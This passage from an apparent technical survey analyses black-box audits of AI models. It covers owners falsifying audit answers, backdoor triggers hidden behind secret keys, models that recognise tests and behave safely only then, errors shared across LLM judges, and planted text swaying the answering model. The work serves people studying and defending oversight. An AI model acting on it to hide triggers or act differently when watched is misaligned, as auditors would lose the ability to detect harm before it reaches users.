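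The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, so by this measure auditing an update is no harder than learning the model. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of samples is enough for either kind of audit. Models with a fixed number of parameters avoid this problem in practice, although the bound for a large network may still call for an impractical number of samples. In an experiment that replaced a logistic regression with a small neural network or a random forest, 1,000 samples were enough to estimate the gap to within 2.3 percentage points on criminal justice data and 0.8 on student data.

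The method assumes that the lender describes its plans truthfully and then deploys one of the approved models. To enforce deployment of an approved model, the verifier could have the lender commit to each new model with a hash, but it would still have to check that the committed model is the one answering customers.

### False answers during the audit

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* covers an owner that falsifies some of its answers during the audit. Each of the verifier's questions contains one applicant from each of k groups, and the owner returns only the differences between the lender's decisions on them. With two groups, the answer is 1 if the lender approves only the first applicant, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it treats them alike. The verifier can't tell from a 0 whether the lender approved both or refused both, so it learns less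 about the model than it would from the individual decisions.

The verifier's task is to find a rule that predicts these comparisons correctly except on a fraction ε of them, from which it can calculate the largest gap between any two groups. Two numbers determine how many questions this takes. The star number s is the largest number of questions for which the class contains one base rule and, for each question, another rule that differs from the base on that question alone. The Daniely–Shwartz dimension D is a counterpart of the VC dimension for answers with more than two values. If the owner is honest, the verifier needs at least order

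max(D, min(s, 1/ε))

questions, and order min(s, D/ε) are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound applies to learning the comparisons. Estimating the gap alone could be easier, because two rules can disagree about many pairs of applicants and still imply the same gap.

To protect against false answers, the verifier replaces each question with several similar ones and takes the most common answer. This works if the owner falsifies each answer with probability at most p, whatever has happened so far, and if similar questions nearly always have the same true answer. If a similar question has a different true answer with probability at most ρ, then the chance that an answer misleads the verifier is at most β = p + ρ − pρ. This must be below one half. For an audit of N questions with error probability δ, each question becomes

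2 ln(2N/δ)/(1 − 2β)²

questions. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.05, this is 43 if the owner falsifies 10% of its answers and 1,082 if it falsifies 40%. In a test on criminal justice data with p = 0.4, the error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 over five runs.

The limit on p is a strong assumption to make about a dishonest owner. A lender that knows which answers matter can falsify nearly all of them, and a majority vote then produces the wrong result.

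### Hiding the questions from the owner

To falsify the answers that matter, an owner has to know what the verifier is asking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted the scams it found. The regulators' searches then found no scams, although Meta had not removed them systematically.

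Very few false answers may be enough. In an audit of 400 decisions divided equally between two groups, each decision changes its group's approval rate by half a percentage point. An owner whose gap exceeds the limit by one percentage point can therefore pass by changing two answers. Suppose the verifier already knows the true answers to k of its questions, for example because it asked them through an ordinary customer account. If the owner falsifies a share r of its answers and can't recognise these k questions, the verifier catches it with probability

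1 − (1 − r)^k.

With two false answers among 400 and k = 5, this is only 2.5%.

In the researchers' protocol, the verifier and the owner first agree on a large set of candidate inputs. The owner answers all of them and commits to the answers. The verifier then fetches a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up database entries without revealing to the owner which ones. The verifier learns nothing about the other answers. For a database with room for about a million one-bit answers, each retrieval takes about a millisecond.

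Suppose the audit again covers two equal groups but now uses 4,000 answers from 20,000 candidates. The true gap is 15 percentage points and the limit is 10. In an open audit, the owner has to falsify at least 100 of the 4,000 answers, or 2.5%. To pass a hidden audit with probability 95%, the owner has to falsify 1,162 of the 20,000, or 5.8%, according to Godinot and colleagues' formula. With 20 known answers, the chance of catching the owner is 40% in the open audit and 70% in the hidden one.

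This improvement comes from the safety margin the owner needs when it can't see the random selection. The size of the candidate set doesn't explain it, because the chance of detection depends on the share of false answers, not their number. An owner willing to risk detection could falsify 2.5% of the candidates and pass about half the time, with the same risk of detection as in an open audit. The researchers also prove only that their number of false answers is enough for the owner, not that the owner needs that many.

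In calculations for seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, hiding the questions often roughly doubled the probability of detection, but it helped little when one group was very small. For a dataset of online posts in which the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, the probability stayed very low even with 50 known answers.

### Models that misbehave only on rare inputs

A verifier may misjudge a model even if its owner answers every question honestly. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies models that misbehave only on certain inputs, called triggers. Nobody has to plant a trigger deliberately. If snow is the trigger for a driving system, the system may encounter it on almost none of its test drives but on nearly every trip once someone in a snowy region buys it.

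Suppose triggers make up at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of inputs in real use, and that each trigger raises the expected harm by L, on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive verifier runs the model on m random test inputs and estimates the average harm in real use. For either the unsafe model or a safe one that matches it on all other inputs, the expected error of the estimate is at least

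(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The last factor is the probability that the test contains no trigger, in which case the two models answer identically. With ε = 0.001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, the expected error after forty reads is at least 12 percentage points.

As in the search for medical records, ln(1/η)/ε random reads are enough to see a trigger with probability 1 − η. With ε = 0.001, about 3,000 reads give a 95% chance of seeing one, and about 4,600 give a 99% chance.

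An adaptive verifier can do better in the driving example by asking for snow. To rule out such searches, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random, so that each new input is a trigger with probability ε however the verifier chooses it. The lower bound on the expected error is then

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

After forty reads, the bound is only 0.024 percentage points, because triggers scattered in this way are, on average, as rare in real use as in tests. Srivastava points out that the construction can't make them common in real use. The adaptive bound therefore doesn't show that a careful verifier would miss a model that often causes harm.

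#### Triggers that depend on a secret key

Cryptography can make triggers common in real use but practically impossible to find in tests. In Srivastava's third result, the model misbehaves only on inputs that pass a hidden mathematical check. Someone with a secret key can prepare inputs that always pass, while a random input practically never does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no verifier with realistic computing power can tell this model from a safe one by querying it, even if the verifier chooses each question based on earlier answers.

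This result requires that the verifier have no access to the function inside the check, because it could use that function to make its own triggers. It also requires someone to supply the prepared inputs in real use, so the theorem describes deliberate sabotage rather than accidental failures, such as a car that fails in snow.

The same idea limits audits of privacy. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. This prevents users of the model from telling whether that person's data was in the training set. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that, if secure digital signatures exist, no audit can establish that a procedure is differentially private only by submitting datasets and examining the returned models. A dishonest company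 could run a private procedure for everyone except holders of a signing key, and reveal the data to those holders. An auditor without the key can't forge a signature, so it sees the same behaviour it would see from an honest company.

Bell and colleagues propose interactive proofs as the alternative. The company commits to its data and proves that it carried out the training steps that guarantee privacy, without revealing the data or the model. Checking such a proof usually takes about as much computation as training. For a class of simpler models that includes logistic regression, they designed a training method that takes less computation to check. With a dataset the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, verification took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. The proof covers how the company trained the model, but the program that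 later answers users could contain a similar backdoor. The company would therefore also have to prove that this program runs the trained model and does nothing else.

Harmful behaviour that is common in real use is easy to find by sampling real inputs. If half of those inputs are triggers, five chosen at random include at least one trigger 97% of the time. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, describes three forms of oversight: audits before release, monitoring during use, and investigating incidents afterwards.

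### Models that recognise a test

A model can also respond to signs that someone is testing it. Srivastava cites earlier work on models that can recognize an evaluation and behave safely during it, but cause harm in real use.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But if a new version causes less harm in tests than the old one and also recognises more of them, the test results alone can't show whether it behaves better in general or only when it suspects a test.

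If suspicion of a test does affect the model's behaviour, its output no longer depends on the input alone. We can write it as f(x, c), where c records whether the model treats x as a test. The verifier reads f(x, test) but makes a claim about f(x, real use). More reads don't help if the model correctly classifies every test as a test. In Srivastava's passive bound, this is the case ε = 0, where the error is at least δL/4 however large m is.

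A model that recognises most tests is almost as difficult to audit as one that recognises them all. Suppose a model suspects a test in 95% of the verifier's reads and never causes harm when it does. Only the other 5% show how it behaves in real use. To rule out a harm rate of 1% in real use with 95% confidence, the verifier needs about 6,000 clean reads instead of 299. Forty reads would include only two informative ones on average. This is a worst case, since a model may suspect a test and still behave as usual.

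The model receives every input, so it could recognise a test and behave differently even if the verifier hides the questions from the owner. The verifier can make tests harder to recognise by drawing the inputs from real use, such as logged conversations. It would also need to reproduce the model's usual surroundings, including its tools and files.

### Access beyond questions

A verifier with access to the model's internals can look for signs of a trigger that don't appear in the output. Srivastava analyses a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal state and guesses whether a trigger is active. Its quality γ is the probability that it correctly flags a trigger plus the probability that it correctly passes a normal input, minus 1. Random guessing has a quality of zero. To estimate the average harm in real use to within r, except with probability η, it is enough to have

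18 ln(12/η)/(γ²r²)

inputs from real use and as many test inputs. If the probe is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input, with r = η = 0.05, this is about 49,000 of each.

By these numbers, the inputs from real use are at least as valuable as the probe. If someone could judge the model's outputs on those inputs directly, a standard bound gives about 740 inputs for the same precision. The probe is therefore most useful when the harm is hard to see in the output. The calculation also requires knowing the probe's error rate, which is hard to measure without examples of the triggers.

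If an ordinary program checks for a secret signature before it releases data, one whole-object question to an answerer that inspects the files could reveal the check. But Srivastava notes that someone could also build such a check into the model's weights, where it wouldn't appear in any source file.

A company could go further and let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like its own staff's. The post *Auditor in a box* proposes such broad access as a first step, before automatic yes/no checks replace it.

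With enough access, evaluators inside a company could compare the audited model with the one customers use, follow updates as they happen and examine records of real use. A verifier that only asks questions can do none of this unless the owner supplies proof. But the company would give up the protection of a cap on yes/no answers. An evaluator with an employee's access may learn far more than 80 bits in a morning, so the company would have to protect its secrets in other ways, such as a confidentiality agreement.

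## What if the language models that ask and answer make mistakes?

An evaluator inside the company can check a surprising answer by opening the file, but an outside verifier receives only one word. In Agentic Witnessing, a language model generates that word. In Rowstron's control experiment, 18 of 63 verdicts changed even though nothing relevant to them had changed. If such errors are independent, the verifier can remove them with a few repeat questions, but repetition doesn't help if the model makes the same error every time.

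### Searching with lies

Mathematicians studied wrong answers to yes/no questions long before language models existed. Alfréd Rényi described a guessing game with wrong answers in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam later asked how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the person answering may lie once. With true answers, 20 questions are enough. With one possible lie, each number can produce q + 1 different patterns of answers to q questions, namely the truthful pattern and one for each place where the lie could fall. The patterns for different numbers must not overlap, so

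1,000,000 × (q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

The smallest q that satisfies this is 25, and Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 questions are enough. Allowing for a single lie therefore requires only five extra questions.

Lies do more damage if their number can grow with the number of questions. Joel Spencer and Peter Winkler showed in 1992 that a questioner who adapts each question to earlier answers can find a hidden number if fewer than a third of the answers are lies. If the questioner has to fix all the questions in advance, the limit falls to a quarter. A single yes/no fact is easier to settle, because the questioner can repeat one question and take the majority answer, which is right if fewer than half of the answers are lies.

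Now suppose that each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. As with falsified answers, the verifier can take a majority vote, and

r = 2 ln(1/δ)/(1 − 2p)²

repetitions reduce the probability of error to δ. The cost rises steeply as p approaches one half, where the answers carry no information.

The changed verdicts give a rough value for p. Two independent runs give different yes/no verdicts when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Setting this equal to 18/63 gives p ≈ 0.17, if we ignore the few verdicts that were neither yes nor no. With this p, the formula gives 22 as the number of runs needed to bring the error below 1%, but an exact calculation shows that the majority of just 11 runs would be wrong about 0.6% of the time.

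Rowstron's audits averaged 38 questions, so 11 complete runs would take about 420, ten times the suggested cap. The answerer could avoid this by answering each question several times inside the enclave and releasing only the majority answer. For each question, the verifier would then learn no more about the owner's data than a single answer can reveal, though the repeats would take more computing time.

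Errors are especially troublesome when violations are rare. Suppose the answerer misjudges 5% of records in each direction. It then flags 5% of the records in a clean dataset and 5.9% of those in a dataset where 1% are medical. Telling these rates apart takes about 6,900 reads, compared with 299 if every judgement is right, and the verifier has to know the error rate precisely. If the errors are independent, the verifier can use fewer reads by asking again about only the flagged records, which would be about 15 of 299 in a clean dataset. But a record that the model misreads every time will stay flagged.

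### Asking the same model again

A language model can give different answers to the same question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the model's majority verdict. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so this was a hard test.

If every task had that same rate, three runs would recover the majority verdict about 95% of the time. In the experiment it took 11, because instability varied widely between tasks. The models never changed their verdict on about a third of the tasks, but on a few their verdicts were nearly random. In the worst case for one of the models, 46% of runs went against the majority, and a task with that rate would need about 420 runs for the same reliability. An average error rate therefore overstates how much repetition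 helps, especially on borderline questions, where it is most needed.

In a smaller test with 10 of the tasks, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases. Repeating one prompt more times would not reveal this, because it only measures more precisely how the model responds to that prompt.

The majority answer from 50 runs can also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The full model was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini but no more accurate.

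The participants wrote their own prompts, so Ding could also check whether errors persisted when the wording changed. For 28% of the questions, every participant who asked GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong result. An audit with 11 runs would report these errors as near-unanimous verdicts.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models judge much better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges, including several released in early 2026. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to pick the correct one of two responses, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference labels 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%. GPT-4o, from 2024, agreed 66.7% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The best rates are far above the 83% implied by Rowstron's changed verdicts, although picking the correct one of two responses is a different task from inspecting a codebase.

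Consistency was a poor guide to quality there too. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, but both favoured a response because of its position on the page, with win rates that differed from an even split by 12.5 and 19 percentage points. Swapping the two responses exposes this kind of bias, which persists when the test is only repeated.

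### Asking several different models

A verifier can't count on models from different companies to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared existing answers from hundreds of models. When two models in one set of 71 both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random picks among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes were also more alike, even across companies.

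Such mistakes are a particular problem when the hidden object is itself a language model. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also understates the accuracy of stronger models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what a panel gains from its size. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of φ, then k judges are worth about

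k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The measured φ was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Differences in item difficulty also make errors coincide, but they explained only 7% of the shortfall in Kohli's main analysis and less than 14% in a finer one.

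A majority vote can even be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote doesn't reliably identify which one.

For an audit, the most dangerous case is two models that both accept a false claim, because then nothing prompts a closer look. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability of this as

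p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each model accepts a false claim and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose both rates are 17%. Independent models would both accept a false claim 3% of the time. With ρ = 0.36, the figure is 8%.

Using one method of reading judgements from the models' internal states, the researchers measured ρ = 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, the share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. A verifier choosing a second model should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about who made it.

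#### Asking the opposite question

A verifier can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In an audit, the verifier could ask whether the code contains any hard-coded passwords and, separately, whether it contains none. This doubles the number of questions but guards against a bias toward answering "yes", which was strong among the 15 open models in the study.

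The check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its two wrong answers are consistent with each other. After the researchers corrected for the tendency to say "yes", contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers. Finding no contradictions therefore doesn't show that the answers are right.

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, predict whether a model's answer is correct by asking the model roughly 50 yes/no follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and recording how probable it makes "yes" each time. A simple formula, fitted to examples with known solutions, combines these probabilities into a score. For GPT-4o-mini on programming problems, a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one 79% of the time.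 The model's confidence in its finished answer, used alone, did little better than chance at 52%.

The model doesn't need to answer the follow-up questions truthfully, as long as the pattern of its replies differs between right and wrong answers. An answerer could ask its model these questions inside the enclave, so they would not count towards the verifier's cap. But someone would first have to collect examples of correct and incorrect audit verdicts to fit the formula.

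### When the two sides judge differently

A judge model can disagree with a human label without making an error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident verdicts in which one judge model contradicted the human labels, and found that three language models repeated 80 or 81 of them. One explanation it considers is that the written criterion clearly pointed to one answer, which the models gave, while the human labelers applied a different standard.

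A company and an auditor can differ in the same way about what counts as harmful. The spot check described earlier treats any disputed label as a lie, so Couteau and colleagues also analyse a model in which the owner and the verifier have different scoring rules. The two scores may differ completely on a share ρ of the inputs and by at most γ on the rest. The average difference is then at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

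If the rates at which the verifier must accept and reject differ by g, the usable gap shrinks to g − 2κ, because the verifier's rule may make an acceptable model look worse by κ and an unacceptable one look better by κ. The owner again splits a stated total, but the verifier tolerates a certain number of mismatches instead of rejecting at the first one.

In the earlier example, the claim is that 2% of outputs are harmful, and the verifier must reject at 7%. With yes/no labels, γ is zero and κ is the share of outputs that the two sides label differently.

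| Outputs labelled differently | Usable gap | Evaluations, compared with no disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 1 × |
| 1% | 3 points | 2.8 × |
| 2% | 1 point | 25 × |
| 2.5% or more | none | no protocol guarantees a correct verdict |

The result in the last row, where κ reaches g/2, holds for any protocol. Suppose the verifier considers 2.5% of outputs harmful. The owner's rule might count none of these as harmful, or it might count all of them plus another 2.5%. Each rule disagrees with the verifier on 2.5% of outputs, but the first gives a harmful rate of zero and the second gives 5%. The verifier's own rule gives the same labels in both cases, and a dishonest owner can behave as if it used the other rule. No number of questions can therefore separate rates that are closer together than these two.

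The protocol certifies the rate according to the owner's rule and assumes that the limit on disagreement is correct. An auditor that wants the rate by its own standard has to allow for a further difference of up to κ. The auditor also has to measure the disagreement, for example by having both sides label the same outputs before either knows which claim is being tested.

Going by published agreement rates, κ will often be too large. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the best judge agreed with human experts on only 85% of the comparisons in MT-Bench, which concerns preferences between responses. A mismatch of 15% requires a gap of more than 30 percentage points. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively correct or incorrect, the best judge's mismatch of 3.6% would still require a gap of more than 7 points, and the claim of 2% against 7% has a gap of only 5. These requirements are for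 the worst case. If disagreements in opposite directions mostly cancel, the two rates will differ by much less than κ, but the verifier can't count on that when the owner has an interest in the result.

Numerical scores cause less trouble when the two sides differ slightly everywhere. Couteau and colleagues describe a variant that counts only differences larger than γ. If the scores always lie within 0.1 of each other and the usable gap is 0.01, this variant needs about one-twentieth as many evaluations as the simpler protocol, ignoring constants.

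In concurrent work from September 2026, Noga Amit, Guy Rothblum and Shafi Goldwasser study proofs in which the owner and the verifier see separate noisy copies of the same data. The noise is persistent, so rereading a wrong entry returns the same wrong value, much as a language model repeats a mistake. If the honest owner has a clean copy and the noise rate is known, an interactive proof exists for every property in NC, the class of properties that shallow circuits can decide. If the honest owner's copy is also noisy or the noise rate is unknown, then under a standard cryptographic assumption, some properties that even shallower circuits can decide have no such proof.

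A verdict can also be robust in the sense of Chen and colleagues, meaning that it still holds when a small share of the answers are wrong. But a verdict that holds with 1% wrong answers may not hold if the two sides disagree about 2% of the outputs.

### When true answers mislead

Even if every answer is true, an adaptive verifier can reach a false conclusion about a population by asking many questions about one fixed sample from it.

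Suppose a verifier has 101 logged conversations with a chatbot and is looking for a rule that predicts which ones are harmful. It tries 39 rules that have nothing to do with harm, such as whether the seventh word has an even number of letters. For each rule, it asks whether the rule is right for more than half of the conversations. If the answer is no, it reverses the rule. It then combines the 39 rules by majority vote and uses its fortieth question to ask whether the combined rule is right more than 60% of the time.

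The answer is probably yes. Once the verifier has chosen each rule's direction, the rule fits the sample slightly better by chance, and is right about any given conversation in it with probability 0.54. A majority vote of 39 such rules is right about 69% of the time on the sample, but would be right half the time on new conversations, because the verifier has used the earlier answers to fit it to these particular 101 conversations.

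Choosing all the criteria before drawing the sample avoids this. The number of samples needed to estimate k averages to a given accuracy then grows only with log k, as in the public lottery described earlier. If questions can depend on earlier answers, and those answers are plain sample averages, the number can grow in proportion to k. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that adding suitable random noise to each answer reduces this growth to about √k. The noise hides details of the particular sample, so later questions can't be tailored to them.

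With n samples, noisy answers can therefore support roughly n² adaptive questions. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman showed in 2014 that, for data with many attributes and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ such questions. Thomas Steinke and Ullman lowered this limit to about n² in 2015, so adding noise is close to the best an efficient method can do. With 1,000 samples, ignoring constants, plain averages stay accurate for about a thousand adaptive questions and noisy averages for about a million.

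Forty yes/no questions are far below these limits, and the number of inputs they require is simple to bound. Once the verifier fixes its strategy, each question depends only on the earlier answers, so there are fewer than 2⁴⁰ questions it could ever ask, and we can treat them all as fixed in advance. With k = 2⁴⁰ in the formula from the public lottery, a gap of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, the audit needs about 100,500 inputs, compared with 23,609 for forty criteria fixed in advance. The cap on questions therefore limits how far the verifier can mislead itself, as well as protecting the owner's secrets.

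This problem arises when a fixed set of test inputs is used to represent a model's behaviour in real use, or a fixed set of records is used to represent all future ones. It does not arise if the claim concerns only the hidden dataset, because a true answer about all of its million records settles the claim.

### Choosing useful questions

A verifier can also waste its questions. If it expects the answer "yes" with probability q, the answer gives it on average

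−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. This is one bit when both answers are equally likely and only 0.47 bits when q is 10%. Forty questions of the second kind yield fewer than 19 bits in total, about as much as 19 well-chosen ones.

The game of twenty questions tests how well a player chooses questions, since the best player splits the remaining candidates evenly each time. Leonardo Bertolazzi and colleagues had ChatGPT play it in 2023 and found that its questions were close to optimal only when they told it to list the remaining candidates after every answer. Newer models may need less help, but the finding suggests a simple precaution for audits, which is to have the verifier's program keep a list of the possibilities still open.

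An audit differs from the game because the verifier has no known list of candidates and may never think of the violation that matters. Suppose it has to check that all the cryptography in a codebase is correct. It might ask whether the code uses a standard library, generates keys randomly and avoids outdated algorithms. The truthful answer to all three questions could be "yes" even if one file contains a home-made cipher with a serious flaw.

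The verifier could ask directly whether any cryptographic component is faulty. That question covers the home-made cipher, but the answerer has to find the right file with a limited number of tool calls and recognise the flaw. Broad questions like this cover the property but give the answerer more work and more chances for error than narrow ones, which can miss part of the property. A sensible audit would use both kinds and investigate further if their answers conflict.

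Text planted in the hidden object can sway the model that answers. Making the owner commit to the files beforehand only stops them from adding such text after seeing the questions. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep the text out without making the audit less accurate. Repetition is a weak defence because all 11 runs of the same model would read the same text.
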